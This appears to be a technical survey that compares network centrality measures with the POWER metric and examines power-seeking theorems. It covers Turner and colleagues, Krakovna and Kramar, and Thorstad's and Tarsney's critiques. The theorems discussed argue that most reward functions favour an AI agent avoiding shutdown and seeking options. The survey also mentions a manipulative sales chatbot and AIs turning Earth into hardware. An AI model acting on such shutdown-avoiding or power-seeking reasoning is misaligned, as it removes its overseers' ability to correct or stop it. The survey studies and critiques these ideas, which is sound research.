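Suppose γ = 0.9 and an agent at Jane learns that its goal is Carol, where it will receive a reward of 1 per step. Its shortest path runs through Ike, Heather and Fernando. The table compares each position's POWER with its value for this goal, which is γ^d/(1 − γ) at d steps from Carol.

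| | Jane | Ike | Heather | Fernando | Carol |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| POWER | 0.817 | 0.885 | 0.940 | **0.951** | 0.914 |
| Value when the goal is Carol | 6.56 | 7.29 | 8.10 | 9.00 | **10.00** |

POWER rises until the agent reaches Fernando and then falls, but the value for the actual goal rises at every step. If the agent paused at Fernando for one step, that value would drop from 9.00 to 8.10. POWER includes goals that the agent might have had but doesn't, and once the agent knows its goal, it has no reason to give up reward to serve those other goals. It would have a reason to stop at Fernando only if it expected its goal to change.

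Edouard Harris, a co-founder of Gladstone AI who has computed POWER in simulated mazes, conjectured that POWER rises and then falls along most agents' routes, but did not test it. In Harris's illustration, AIs that want paperclips, thumbtacks or pencils would all turn the Earth into computing hardware before starting on their own products. In the kite, with γ = 0.9, POWER rises and then falls on the way to five of the nine goals of an agent starting at Jane. On the way to the other four (Ike, Heather, Fernando and Garth), it only rises, because the agent stops at or before the peak. For an agent going from Fernando to Jane, POWER falls all the way.

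Harris also describes the hardware stage as having high POWER because many different agents pass through it. Nodes that many agents pass through often do have high POWER, but Ike has little, even though all agents from Jane must pass through it. Harris expects an agent that has fully achieved its goal to end with zero POWER, but POWER never falls below 1/2 when rewards are uniformly distributed.

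### Unreliable links

Links in real networks can fail, whereas the graph so far has been fixed. The obvious way to allow for this is to calculate betweenness for every possible version of the network and average the results, weighted by probability. Suppose the link between Heather and Ike works with probability p and every other link always works. Pairs of nodes that no path connects contribute nothing. When the link is down, no shortest path passes through Heather, so her expected score is 14p. Fernando's is 3.33 + 5p, because 3.33 of his 8.33 comes from pairs that don't need the link. Heather therefore leads only if the link works more than 10/27 of the time, or about 37%.

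In *Betweenness-Central Nodes Under Uncertainty* (2026), Bao, Kontou and Vogiatzis proposed a centrality measure for networks whose links fail and recover. They imagine an inspection crew stationed at the most central node. In each period the network changes, and the crew moves to the node with the highest betweenness in the connected part it occupies. The process ends when that part becomes too small or an outside event stops it. This makes it an absorbing Markov chain, a random process in which the next position depends only on the current one and which eventually enters a state it never leaves. A node's score is the expected number of periods the crew spends there before the process ends, divided by the expected total number of periods.

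The results can differ considerably from averaged betweenness. In one of the paper's examples, three triangles are each connected to a central hub by a single link, and the three links differ in reliability. Ordinary betweenness on the full network gives the same score to the three triangle nodes that connect to the hub, while averaged betweenness ranks them by link reliability. The new measure also ranks the node with the most reliable link first, but it ranks the node with the least reliable link second. When that link fails, a crew stationed at the node is stuck in its triangle, where the node is still the local centre, so the crew accumulates time at the node.

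Averaged betweenness is the better predictor of where agents pass. If each agent knows which links work before it sets off, this measure is still the probability that an agent passes through a node. The crew's score describes how the centre moves. If agents discover failures only on the way, neither measure is enough, because a cautious agent may prefer a longer route with more reliable links.

### Eigenvector centrality and long walks

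Eigenvector centrality reflects the number of long walks from a node. To count a node's walks of a given length, add up its neighbours' counts for walks one step shorter. Diane has 6 walks of one step, 24 of two steps, 108 of three and 462 of four. Jane has 1, 2, 4 and 14. As walks get longer, the factor by which each additional step multiplies every count approaches λ, here about 4.31, and the ratios between nodes' counts approach the ratios between their eigenvector scores. Allowing the agent to stay put at every node raises λ by exactly 1 and leaves the scores unchanged.

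An agent whose only aim was to make its path as unpredictable as possible would care about these counts. The usual measure of unpredictability is entropy, which equals ln n for a choice among n equally likely options. An ordinary random walker maximises the entropy of its next step, but this doesn't maximise the entropy of the whole path, because a step into a dead end leaves few options for later.

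Burda, Duda and colleagues (2008), in *Localization of maximal entropy random walk*, worked out the rule that does. The walker should move from node i to a neighbouring node j with probability

P(i → j) = x(j) / (λ x(i))

where x is the eigenvector score. Multiplying these probabilities along a walk of t steps cancels every score except the first and the last, which leaves x(end) / (λ^t x(start)). All walks with the same length and the same endpoints are therefore equally likely. In the long run, the walker spends a share x(i)² of its time at node i, if the squares of the scores sum to 1. This is because a long walk that is at i at some moment consists of a past and a future, and the number of possibilities for each is proportional to x(i). Although eigenvector centrality itself concerns walks that start at a node, its square thus gives the proportion of long walks that are at the node at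 a typical moment.

From Heather in the kite, the ordinary random walker moves to Ike one time in three, while the entropy-maximising walker does so 5.7% of the time. The table shows how each walker divides its time among the nodes.

| Node | Ordinary random walk | Maximal entropy random walk |
|---|---|---|
| Diane | 16.7% | 23.1% |
| Fernando, Garth (each) | 13.9% | 15.8% |
| Heather | 8.3% | 3.8% |
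| Ike | 5.6% | 0.2% |
| Jane | 2.8% | 0.01% |

Heather lies on the most shortest paths, but a maximal-entropy random walk spends less than 4% of its time at her, because most long walks stay in the dense group. Ochab (2012), in *Maximal-entropy random walk unifies centrality measures*, found a similar divide in artificial networks of 200 nodes with built-in communities. Measures based on the maximal-entropy walk gave almost the same results, while closeness and betweenness were the most distinct of the ten measures compared. Eigenvector centrality is therefore a poor substitute for betweenness in predicting which nodes agents will pass through.

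### Agents that seek entropy instead of reward

Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error to collect reward. The entropy-regularised version subtracts a penalty for departing from a default policy, usually one that chooses every action equally often. *Entropy Regularized Reinforcement Learning Using Large Deviation Theory* (Arriojas, Adamczyk and colleagues, 2021) solves the long-run version of this problem with an eigenvector. It multiplies each default transition probability by e^(βr), where r is the reward and β sets the weight of reward relative to the penalty. If u is the relevant dominant eigenvector of the resulting table and ρ is its eigenvalue, the best probability of moving from i to j is the table's entry for that move times u(j)/(ρu(i)). This has the same form as the rule for the maximal entropy walk.

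The two rules give the same behaviour only for a particular reward. If all rewards are zero, the table contains only the default probabilities, u is the same everywhere, and the agent remains an ordinary random walker. It becomes the maximal entropy walker when the reward is ln(k)/β in every state with k available moves. The factor e^(βr) is then k, which cancels the default probability of 1/k and leaves a table with 1 for each available move and 0 elsewhere.

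Ramírez-Ruiz, Grytskyy and colleagues (2022), in *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy future action-state path space*, point out the same difference. An agent that maximises plain entropy prefers states with many available actions, but one that maximises entropy relative to a uniform default does not, so an entropy bonus doesn't automatically make an agent seek options.

Their own agents receive no reward and maximise discounted plain entropy. With deterministic moves and the simplest weights, the value of a state is

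V(s) = ln Σ exp(γV(s′)), summed over the states s′ that the agent can move to.

When γ is close to 0, this is approximately the logarithm of the number of available moves, so the agent ranks states by degree, as an impatient POWER-seeker does. As γ approaches 1, the exponentials behave like walk counts and the ranking approaches eigenvector centrality. A patient POWER-seeker in a reversible world with one random goal would also want to keep its options open, but it would rank states by closeness, which measures how quickly it can reach possible goals rather than how many paths it could take.

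Reward-free agents can still converge on resources. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues put an entropy-seeking agent in a simulated arena of four rooms, each with a food source in one corner. The agent needed energy to move and lost one unit per step. It roamed through all four rooms, but when its energy was low it headed for food with little or no randomness. A random walker starved before it had seen much of the arena, and an agent rewarded for food spent most of its time near one source. The entropy-seeking agent used food as a means to keep moving, so food was an instrumental target even though the agent had no final goal in the usual sense.

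*Maximum Entropy Exploration Without the Rollouts* (Adamczyk, Kamoski and Kulkarni, 2026) also uses eigenvectors, but for a different entropy objective. Its agent spreads its time as evenly as possible over all combinations of state and action. In the kite, if every action is a move along an edge, the ordinary random walk already spreads its time exactly evenly. That agent would visit Jane once in 36 steps, compared with about once in 8,000 for the agent that maximises the entropy of its path.

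### Causal entropic forces

Wissner-Gross and Freer (2013), in *Causal Entropic Forces*, applied a related idea to mechanical systems. They define the causal path entropy of a state as the entropy of all the paths the system might take over a fixed time τ, given random disturbances. A force pushes the system in the direction that increases this entropy fastest. In their simulations, the force moved a particle to the centre of a box and made a cart swing up a hanging pole and balance it. In another, a disc used a smaller disc to free a third from a tube that the first disc could not enter. In the last, two discs pulled on a string together to bring an object within reach. They suggest that such forces might be the basis of a general model of adaptive behaviour.

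The particle doesn't help to decide between measures, because the centre of a box is also the point with the smallest average distance to other points. Kappen (2013), in *Comment*, raised a more basic problem. When time advances in steps, the entropy of a path is the sum of the entropies added at each step. If the random disturbances are equally strong everywhere, each step adds the same amount wherever the system is, even if it bounces off a wall, so all starting states have the same path entropy and the force is zero. Kappen allows that hidden variables might explain the tool and cooperation puzzles, but not the particle or the pole.

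A similar objection applies to state graphs. If every node has the same number of edges, k, then a random walk of t steps has an entropy of t × ln k from any starting point, and all eigenvector scores are equal. This is true even if the graph consists of two halves joined by a single edge, where betweenness would single out the two ends of that edge. The same problem arises in a gridworld where the agent always has the same set of actions and stays where it is when it walks into a wall, so counting sequences of actions gives a corridor the same score as an open hall.

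### Many walks, few outcomes

Small differences in how many edges nodes have can greatly change where a maximal entropy random walker spends its time. Burda and colleagues removed a few edges at random from a 40-by-40 square grid of nodes whose opposite sides were joined. An ordinary random walker visits a node with three edges three-quarters as often as one with four. But once enough edges were missing, the maximal entropy walker spent nearly all its time in the largest roughly circular region with none missing. Burda and colleagues argue that any fixed proportion of missing edges has this effect if the grid is large enough. According to *Non-Backtracking Centrality Based Random Walk on Networks* (2018), the walker can become concentrated on a few large hubs and their neighbours in networks with very unequal degrees.

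A preference for dense regions isn't the same as a preference for having many possible outcomes. For example, a graph could have five states that are all directly connected to each other, with one of them also joined to the top of a tree in which every state leads down to two more, for ten levels. The tree has 2,047 states, but the λ of such a tree stays below 2√2 (about 2.83) at any depth, while the five-state cluster has a λ of 4 on its own. The cluster therefore contains far more long walks, but they keep revisiting the same five states.

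The maximal entropy walker would spend about 98% of its time in the cluster and 2% in the tree. But if every state were equally likely to be the agent's goal, there would be a 99.8% chance that the goal was in the tree. The top of the tree has the highest closeness, and it is where a sufficiently patient agent with an unknown goal should wait. Every path between the tree and the cluster also passes through it.

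## Theory: choices that cannot be undone

In a reversible world, differences in POWER shrink as the agent becomes more patient, but a move it can't undo has a lasting effect. Suppose one door leads to shutdown, a terminal state, and another leads to a hall from which the agent can step into any of three terminal states. If rewards are uniform between 0 and 1, shutdown has a POWER of 1/2 and the hall has a POWER of 3/4 at every discount factor.

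Turner and colleagues prove that as γ approaches 1 and the agent becomes more patient, moving can preserve or reduce its POWER but never increase it in the limit. If s can reach s′, the limiting POWER of s is at least that of s′, and it is strictly greater exactly when s can reach some cycle that s′ cannot. A cycle is a loop of states that the agent can repeat forever, including staying in a single state. Cycles matter because an agent with a fixed policy in a finite world eventually repeats itself, and if it is patient enough, the rewards it collects before then hardly matter. In the kite, every node can reach every cycle, so all nodes have the same POWER in the limit.

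### Two rooms and a shutdown state

The main example in the 2021 version of the paper has eight states. From the start, the agent can enter the left room, enter the right room or shut down, and it can never return. Each room has an entrance and two inner states, L1 and L2 on the left and R1 and R2 on the right. The agent can go from the entrance to either inner state and then back and forth between the two. The only difference between the rooms is that the agent can stay in either R1 or R2 on the right, but only in L1 on the left.

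Turner and colleagues compare the rooms by counting how often the agent visits each state in each possible future, with later visits discounted. An agent that goes right and stays in R1 visits the start once, the entrance γ times and R1 γ² + γ³ + … = γ²/(1 − γ) times. These discounted counts make up the future's visit distribution. The value of a future is the sum of each state's reward times its discounted count. The visit distributions available from a state are therefore the agent's options there, and they do not depend on the reward function.

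One set of options contains a copy of another if swapping some pairs of states turns every option in the second set into an option in the first. Here, we swap the two entrances, L1 with R1, and L2 with R2. Every option the agent has on the left then has a mirror image on the right, but staying in R2 has no counterpart on the left.

If a reward function makes going left strictly better than going right, swapping the rewards of the paired states makes going right strictly better. After the swap, the mirror image of the best plan on the left is worth what that plan was worth before. Each plan on the left is worth what its mirror image was worth before, which was at most the old value of going right. For example, if L1 and L2 give a reward of 1 per step and all other states give 0, the agent should go left. After the swap, R1 and R2 give a reward of 1 and all other states give 0, so the agent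 should go right.

This is the basis for the phrase "most reward functions". A reward function for the eight states is a list of eight numbers, and if they are all different, there are 40,320 ways to assign them to the states. Turner and colleagues call the set of these rearrangements the reward function's orbit. By their definition, going right is optimal for most reward functions if, in every orbit, at least as many members strictly favour right over left as the other way round. The swap proves this because it pairs each member that favours left with its own partner that favours right.

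The argument works for every γ and doesn't assume a distribution over goals. It also applies when a designer has one particular reward function in mind, since that function has an orbit too. But it gives every rearrangement the same weight, and designers might be far more likely to choose some than others.

Exact copies are hard to find in a complicated world. Turner and colleagues suggest that a robot crossing a room with a vase will tend not to break it immediately, because that would reduce its options. In the two-room example, neither room contains an exact copy of the shutdown option, because going right leads to a state that the agent has to leave again and shutting down does not. Comparing the rooms with shutdown therefore requires a different argument, which ignores the states the agent passes through on the way.

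### Counting end states

Here, an end state is any state where the agent can stay forever, even if it could also leave. Terminal states are the end states it can't leave. Suppose every future worth considering finishes in one of n end states, and each can be reached through only one of the moves available now. If γ is close enough to 1, the agent should head for the end state with the highest reward. If the rewards are drawn independently from the same continuous distribution, each end state is equally likely to have the highest reward, so a move that leads to k of them is optimal with probability k/n.

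With one shutdown state and three other end states, avoiding shutdown is optimal with probability 3/4. In the two-room world, the agent can avoid shutdown by staying in L1, R1 or R2, but the probability is slightly higher than 3/4 because it can also alternate between L1 and L2, which is worthwhile if L2 has a high reward. With uniform rewards and γ approaching 1, going right is optimal for 47.1% of reward functions, going left for 29.4% and shutting down for 23.5%. An agent that maximizes only the next step's reward would choose each of the three moves for a third of reward functions.

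Turner and colleagues apply the count to a small gridworld from an AI textbook, where a far-sighted agent avoids a given end state for 10/11 of reward functions. If that state stands for shutdown, and the agent will be forced into it unless it acts to prevent this, then prevention is optimal for 10/11 of reward functions "no matter how complex the preventative action". This is true in the limit as γ approaches 1, but complexity matters a great deal when γ is fixed.

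For example, suppose the agent can shut down now or take a fixed 20-step detour and then choose from ten other end states. All rewards are independent and uniform. The detour and the choice after it have an average value per step of

(1 − γ²⁰) × 1/2 + γ²⁰ × 10/11

and because the shutdown reward is uniform between 0 and 1, shutting down is optimal with a probability of 1 minus this average. The result is 45% at γ = 0.9, 16.5% at γ = 0.99 and 9.9% at γ = 0.999, compared with 1/11, or 9.1%, in the limit. An agent with a horizon of ten steps would accept shutdown almost half the time, because most of what it cares about happens during the detour.

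The count also measures only where agents settle. A patient robot is unlikely to idle forever at one spot in a room, but it may well cross that spot. Entering a state means staying there only if the state is terminal, so agents that don't want to end up in a terminal state have to avoid it altogether. Turner and colleagues use this to argue that most reward functions favour avoiding immediate death in the video game Pac-Man, even though few of them resemble the game's actual score.

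### A bound for every reward function

The fraction k/n holds when rewards are independent and have the same distribution. Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, proved a matching lower bound without that assumption. If one set of options contains m separate copies of another, the larger set is at least as good for at least m/(m + 1) of the rearrangements of any reward function. In the two-room world, the three other end states provide three copies of shutdown, so a fully far-sighted agent does best by avoiding shutdown for at least three-quarters of the rearrangements.

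They illustrate the proof with a simplified Pac-Man that has three outcomes: dying to a ghost, eating a cherry and eating an apple. Assigning these outcomes utilities of 10, 5 and 0 in some order gives six possible arrangements. If death has utility 10, swapping its utility with the cherry's or the apple's produces an arrangement that favours survival. Each of the two arrangements that favour death therefore leads to two that favour survival, and these four are all different.

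The bound is slightly weaker when the options don't divide evenly. *The More Power At Stake, The Stronger Instrumental Convergence Gets* considers a case with two end states after death and 51 after survival. The 51 contain 25 separate copies of the pair, which gives a bound of 25/26, or 96.2%. The post conjectures that the true bound is the simple ratio, 51/53, which is less than a tenth of a percentage point higher.

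The agent doesn't have to be optimal for this. In the Pac-Man example, an agent that always picks the outcome with the lowest utility also survives in four of the six arrangements. An agent that picks at random among outcomes worth at least 3 is certain to survive in two arrangements and has an even chance in the other four. The important property is what Turner and Tadepalli call retargetability, which means that rearranging the utilities can redirect the agent from death to the other outcomes. An agent that always chooses death is not retargetable.

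Retargetability also depends on what the agent can do. Turner and Tadepalli give the example of Montezuma's Revenge, an adventure game where the player collects keys, swords and other items across many rooms. DQN, an early deep reinforcement learning program, never got the key it needed to leave the first room, so changing the rewards for items couldn't make it leave. A program that can explore three more rooms can reach a sword as well as the key, and it will leave the first room if the sword is worth more than the key. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that more capable training methods will be more retargetable and so produce stronger tendencies to seek power.

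Researchers disagree about how far these theorems apply to real AI systems. In 2023, the author of *The More Power At Stake* added a note calling the post "beautiful, correct in its narrow technical claims, and practically irrelevant to alignment", because trained systems are not optimal and reward functions are not their goals. Thorstad's *What power seeking theorems do not show* examines whether such theorems support predictions of existential risk from AI.

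### Centralities when moves go one way

The two-room world is small enough to compare the measures directly. In the table, distances and walks follow the arrows outward from each state. Harmonic centrality, a common replacement for closeness, is the sum of 1/d over all other states, where d is the distance to each, so an unreachable state adds nothing. Eigenvector centrality counts staying in place as a move where that is allowed, and is scaled so that the highest score is 1. POWER is calculated for uniformly distributed rewards as γ approaches 1.

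| State | POWER | Closeness | Harmonic | Eigenvector | Betweenness | Reachable end states |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | **0.808** | **0.64** | **5** | 0.5 | 0 | **4** |
| Right entrance | 0.667 | 0 | 2 | **1** | **2** | 2 |
| R1, R2 | 0.667 | 0 | 1 | **1** | 0 | 2 |
| Left entrance | 0.583 | 0 | 2 | 0 | **2** | 1 |
| L1, L2 | 0.583 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Shutdown | 0.500 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

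If any state is unreachable, the total distance is infinite and closeness is 0. Every state except the start therefore scores 0, including both rooms and shutdown. Averaging only over reachable states is worse, because both entrances and all four inner states would then score 1, ahead of the start's 0.64. They score this high because they have so few states left to reach, all one step away.

Eigenvector centrality gives the right room the highest score and the left room zero. The number of walks in the right room doubles with each step, because the agent always has two moves there. In the left room it grows by a factor of only about 1.62 per step, so the left room's share of all walks shrinks toward zero. The start scores half as much as the right room, even though the agent can do everything from the start that it can do from the right room.

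On a graph with no cycles, eigenvector centrality gives every state a score of 0. A state with no onward moves scores 0, so the states that lead only to it also score 0, and so on back to the start. Letting the agent stay in the terminal states allows nonzero scores, but the equations then have many solutions, one for each way of assigning scores to those states. Setting the terminal states' scores to 1 gives a unique solution, but every other state's score is then the number of routes from it to the terminal states, even when many of those routes end in the same place.

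Betweenness gives a terminal state 0 in any graph, because no path continues past it. That looks like the right score for shutdown, but R1 and R2 also score 0, so an end state that most agents avoid gets the same score as one that many of them want. The start also scores 0, because no path leads into it.

Harmonic centrality and decay centrality at least rank shutdown below both rooms. Neither needs special treatment for unreachable states, since 1/d and γ^d both go to 0 as d grows. But they cannot distinguish the two rooms, because neither measures whether the agent can stay where it arrives. This can cause serious errors. Suppose nine states lie ahead of the agent in a line, and it can stay only in the last. The agent has no choices, so the POWER of its starting state is 1/2. A fork with two terminal states has a POWER of 2/3. But the line's starting state has the higher harmonic centrality,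 2.83 against 2, and at γ = 0.9 it has about three times the decay centrality.

A count of reachable end states correctly ranks the right room above the left. It ties the left room with shutdown because it leaves out the value of alternating between L1 and L2. Counting longer cycles as well would break that tie, though a longer cycle is worth less than an additional end state. The count also leaves out delay, so ten distant end states would score the same as ten nearby ones. That is appropriate for a very patient agent, but not for a less patient one.

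### When the more probable move leads to less POWER

Even POWER doesn't always predict which move an agent will make. Turner first interpreted the 2019 results as showing that optimal agents tend to seek power in general. Rohin Shah, a co-author, and Vanessa Kosoy, another AI safety researcher, pointed out that the results did not show this, and Turner withdrew the claim in December 2019. *Clarifying Power-Seeking and Instrumental Convergence* (TurnTrout, 2019), which he published under his online name, gives a counterexample that Shah had suggested.

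In this example, a person can go to college and then choose between two careers, or go to trade school for a third. They can still go to college after trade school, so trade school leaves all three careers open, while college leaves only two. For a patient agent with uniform rewards, POWER is therefore 3/4 at trade school and 2/3 at college. But if the three careers are equally likely to be the best, two-thirds of agents should go straight to college, because trade school would only delay them.

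The two quantities differ because POWER averages how well agents do, while the probability counts how many agents prefer each move. A minority gains a lot from access to the third career, which raises the average for trade school. The majority loses only a little by going there first, but that is enough to make them choose college. Turner and colleagues compare this to the difference between a mean and a median.

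The two-thirds figure is correct when only the careers have rewards. If the schools have independent uniform rewards too, some patient agents will go to trade school first because it has a higher reward than any career. Each school is then the optimal first choice for exactly half of reward functions. But if college leads to three careers instead of two, going straight to college is optimal for 3/5 of reward functions, although trade school still has more POWER.

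A narrower version of the withdrawn claim holds for forks where each branch closes off the other. If the end states reachable through one branch contain a copy of those reachable through the other, then for a fully far-sighted agent the first branch tends to have more POWER and to be optimal. Turner and colleagues think such forks are reasonably common in environments with irreversible actions. The college example isn't such a fork, because trade school doesn't close off college.

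The centralities disagree here in the same way. Harmonic centrality is 3 for trade school and 2 for college, the same order as POWER. Betweenness is 1 for trade school and 4 for college. The dependency of the starting point, which counts only routes that begin there, is 1 for trade school and 2 for college. Dividing these dependencies by 3, the number of careers, gives exactly the share of agents that choose each school.

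## Theory: how the ranking depends on the state description and the mix of goals

All the comparisons so far started from a given state graph and goal distribution, but someone has to choose both. The graph depends on which situations count as different states, and that choice alone can move a node from near the bottom of a ranking to the top.

### Splitting one state into eight

In the kite with one random goal, suppose we draw Jane's position in more detail, as a room with eight spots. The agent can move between Ike and any spot, and between any two spots. The world is unchanged, but the graph now has 17 nodes instead of 10. The table gives scores on the old and new graphs, with POWER at γ = 0.9 and every node equally likely to be the goal. Betweenness is given as a share of the possible pairs.

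| Node | Degree | Closeness | Betweenness | Eigenvector | POWER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diane | **6** → 6 | 0.600 → 0.372 | 10.2% → 3.1% | **0.48** → 0.002 | 0.944 → 0.855 |
| Fernando, Garth | 5 → 5 | **0.643** → 0.457 | 23.1% → 21.5% | 0.40 → 0.007 | **0.951** → 0.893 |
| Heather | 3 → 3 | 0.600 → 0.552 | **38.9%** → 52.5% | 0.20 → 0.04 | 0.940 → 0.924 |
| Ike | 2 → **9** | 0.429 → **0.571** | 22.2% → **53.3%** | 0.05 → **0.34** | 0.885 → **0.932** |
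| Jane (each spot) | 1 → 8 | 0.310 → 0.444 | 0 → 0 | 0.01 → 0.33 | 0.817 → 0.892 |

Ike was the second-worst place to wait on the original map. On the new map, Ike ranks first on all four centralities and has the most POWER at every discount factor. The centralities change because they are calculated by counting nodes, and Jane's room now counts as eight. POWER changes because every node is equally likely to be the goal, so the probability that the goal is in Jane's room rises from 1/10 to 8/17.

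The state description can also change how likely an agent is to avoid shutdown. With one shutdown state and three other end states, a fully far-sighted agent avoids shutdown with probability 3/4. But if the description distinguishes eight shutdown states, say by where a robot's arm comes to rest, and each has its own independent reward, that probability falls to 3/11.

### A log of past actions

In an online debate about the theorems, one critic took splitting to its limit by adding a log of all the agent's past actions to the state. The log affects nothing else, but different sequences of actions now always lead to different states because their logs differ. If the agent always has the same number of actions, the graph becomes a tree with the same number of branches at every state.

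In such a tree, every state has an identical copy of the whole tree ahead of it. If the rewards are independent and have the same distribution, the best future from each state has the same average value, so all states have equal POWER. Outward degree is also the same for every state, as is decay centrality where its sum is finite. The agent and its surroundings haven't changed, but there is no longer any state that most goals favour.

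For this to work, the log must continue after shutdown. If shutdown ended the agent's choices, the tree would have a branch with only one possible future. The critic thought an ordinary object could serve as the log, such as a security camera whose recordings are part of the state. Turner answered that a camera can't record the choices of an agent that no longer exists, so only a supernatural log would work.

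Turner also pointed out that the log changes the goals. Independent rewards in the tree are rewards for entire histories, so a reward can favour any sequence of actions by giving 1 to logs that begin with it and 0 to all others. Turner accepted that most goals of this kind favour no particular behaviour. But the original goals depended only on the world, and if they are carried over to the tree, the agent makes the same choices as before and avoids shutdown just as often.

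Turner's main reply was that the program's design and its environment determine the state description. The designers fix which inputs the program receives and which actions it can take, and the environment then determines which state follows which. Saying that death by the red ghost in Pac-Man is 5 googolplex different states is a claim about the program's inputs, and it is false unless a reward function could distinguish those states. Turner agreed that if the claim were true, optimal policies would tend to have Pac-Man die immediately.

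This reply determines the graph only for a given program, and a forecaster may not know which program people will build. Another participant noted that designers choose the inputs, and that a Pac-Man program could lump everything after survival into one state, which would remove the tendency to survive. Turner proposed weighting the designs by how likely people are to build them. He found it plausible that the choice makes little difference in practice, but did not claim that this is so.

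The reply can also support the critic. If a chatbot takes in the whole conversation, its state is a log of that conversation. Turner agreed that if the state is only text, and the chatbot can always add more, POWER is constant and there are no convergent targets. But the critic was worried about a sales chatbot that manipulates its customer to gain control of computers, and to represent that, the state has to include the world outside the conversation.

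### Dreamland

A designer could also split states deliberately. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) modifies the two-room world by replacing the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that represent harmless internal processes, such as counting sheep. The agent can move between any two states in Dreamland but can never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a copy of everything the agent could do in either room, so by the theorem of Turner and colleagues most reward functions favour entering it. If Dreamland has 97 states, the agent can stay in any of them, and rewards are independent and uniform, a fully far-sighted agent enters with a probability of about 97%.

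Thorstad sees a dilemma here. If most agents would enter Dreamland, designers have an easy fix for shutdown avoidance, so the threat is not durable. If a sophisticated agent would instead notice that the states are much the same and value them about equally, then counting states is a poor guide to its behaviour, yet the argument that it will avoid shutdown relies on counting them.

The second answer seems right, but it is less damaging than Thorstad suggests. A forecaster can count only the outcomes that goals are likely to distinguish. Dreamland then counts about as much as shutdown, while two rooms in which the agent can do different things to the outside world still count for more. But the forecaster can no longer claim to need no assumptions about goals, because someone has to decide which outcomes a goal is likely to treat as different. Centrality scores for the graph also mean little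 without that decision.

### Goals that an agent might have had

Thorstad's other main objection would apply even if everyone agreed on the states. He describes an agent in the two-room world that values shutdown at 3, the inner states on the left at 2 each, those on the right at 1 each, and everything else at 0. This agent shuts down. Swapping the 3 with one of the 1s would make it go right, and most rearrangements of its values would make it avoid shutdown. But the agent acts on the values it has. Thorstad calls facts about the rearrangements "motivationally inert" and argues that they matter only if the agent could easily have ended up with one of those rearrangements. The theorems include no model of learning that would show this.

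His analogy is a man who helps an old lady across the street instead of robbing her. The man could also have blackmailed or murdered her. Each additional crime he could commit adds rearrangements of his values that favour crime, but it hardly makes him more likely to commit one. Thorstad's earlier *What power-seeking theorems do not show* makes a similar point about designers. The theorems describe what might happen if people used no judgment in designing an agent, while a forecaster wants to know what happens given the choices they will make.

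Thorstad also objects that the theorems are about avoiding shutdown and keeping options open, while Turner and colleagues only conjecture that agents will accumulate resources at others' expense. An agent can value power without wanting enough of it to disempower humanity.

Turner and Tadepalli's retargetability results partly answer the inertness objection. They apply to training processes as well as to finished agents, so a rearrangement can mean running the same process with different rewards. People do train with different rewards, and a training method that did not respond to them would be of little use. But the theorem gives every rearrangement equal weight, so it does not establish how many of the agents people actually train will avoid shutdown.

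The result also depends on whether rewards are rearranged among actions or among final situations. In one version of Turner and Tadepalli's Montezuma's Revenge example, the player will die unless it first climbs down a ladder, which is one of five possible actions. If the agent picks the action with the highest reward, at least four-fifths of the rearrangements of those rewards lead to death. If it picks its final situation by reward, most rearrangements favour climbing down and surviving. Turner and Tadepalli consider retargetability over actions less worrying, but also less useful. They add that their results give no reason to worry about an agent whose goals match human interests.

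### A result for trained agents

Krakovna and Kramar (2023) tried to account for training in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*. They define the training-compatible goal set as all reward functions for which the agent's behaviour in training was optimal. In the video game CoinRun, for example, the coin was always at the end of the level during training, so "get the coin" and "reach the end" both fit the agent's behaviour. When researchers put the coin elsewhere, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

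Now suppose the agent enters a new situation from which it can't get back to any state it saw in training, and it can choose to shut down. Rewards for unseen states had no effect on its behaviour in training, so swapping them gives another training-compatible goal. The proof then has three steps:

1. Take a goal for which shutting down is optimal, and a state that the agent could reach and keep revisiting. Let V be the expected number of visits, with later ones discounted. Shutdown pays only once in this model, so if V is greater than 1 and no reward is negative, the shutdown state must have a higher reward than the other state.
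2. Swap the two rewards. The agent can now collect the higher reward V times instead of collecting the lower one once, so shutting down is no longer optimal.
3. If n states have V greater than 1, each goal that favours shutdown yields n different goals that don't. The agent therefore avoids shutdown for at least n/(n + 1) of the goals in the set.

The discount factor does not have to be very close to 1. At γ = 0.9, V is greater than 1 for any state that the agent can reach within 22 steps and then stay in. However, the result depends heavily on the assumption that shutdown gives its reward only once. In the earlier example of a 20-step detour to ten end states, shutting down was optimal 45% of the time at γ = 0.9, because its reward continued forever, as in the model of Turner and colleagues. If the reward comes only once, shutting down is optimal at most 1/11 (9.1%) of the time, about a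 fifth as often.

Krakovna and Kramar list their simplifying assumptions, the most doubtful of which is that training picks a goal at random from the compatible set. CoinRun supports the claim that different goals can fit the same training, but not that each is equally likely. The result also requires the new situation to be completely cut off from the old ones. Thorstad expects goals to generalise wrongly less often as training covers a broader range of environments, and an agent trained this way would also meet fewer situations cut off from those in training. So the theorem shows that good behaviour in training doesn't rule out shutdown avoidance, but n/(n + 1) shouldn't be read as a probability for any particular system.

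### Positions that power cannot rank

Philosophers have asked what still holds if one assumes almost nothing about the agent's goals. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, considers agents that care only about the final outcome of a series of choices and chance events. He assumes that every outcome is equally likely to be the favourite and that any pattern of preferences is possible except indifference between all outcomes. A position's power depends on the set of lotteries the agent can bring about from there, where a lottery assigns a probability to each outcome.

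If one position offers every lottery that another does, plus some more, a random agent is more likely to choose the first. If the first also extends the other's range in every direction, the agent is almost certain to choose it and would accept at least a small risk to get there. Tarsney argues that survival usually qualifies, because an agent that stays alive can still do nothing. Free information qualifies in the weaker sense that it never removes a lottery, since the agent can ignore what it learns.

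Most real choices open some possibilities and close others, and Tarsney proves that no ranking can cover all of them. With four possible outcomes, his proof compares the following two positions:

- In the first, the agent can rule out one outcome, and the other three are then equally likely.
- In the second, it can raise the probability of one outcome to 1/2, and each of the others then has a probability of 1/6.

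An easy-to-please agent, which values three outcomes at 1 and one at 0, gets 1 from the first position and 5/6 from the second. A hard-to-please agent, which values one outcome at 1 and three at 0, gets 1/3 and 1/2. Tarsney's assumptions allow a population made up almost entirely of either type, so neither position is the convergent choice.

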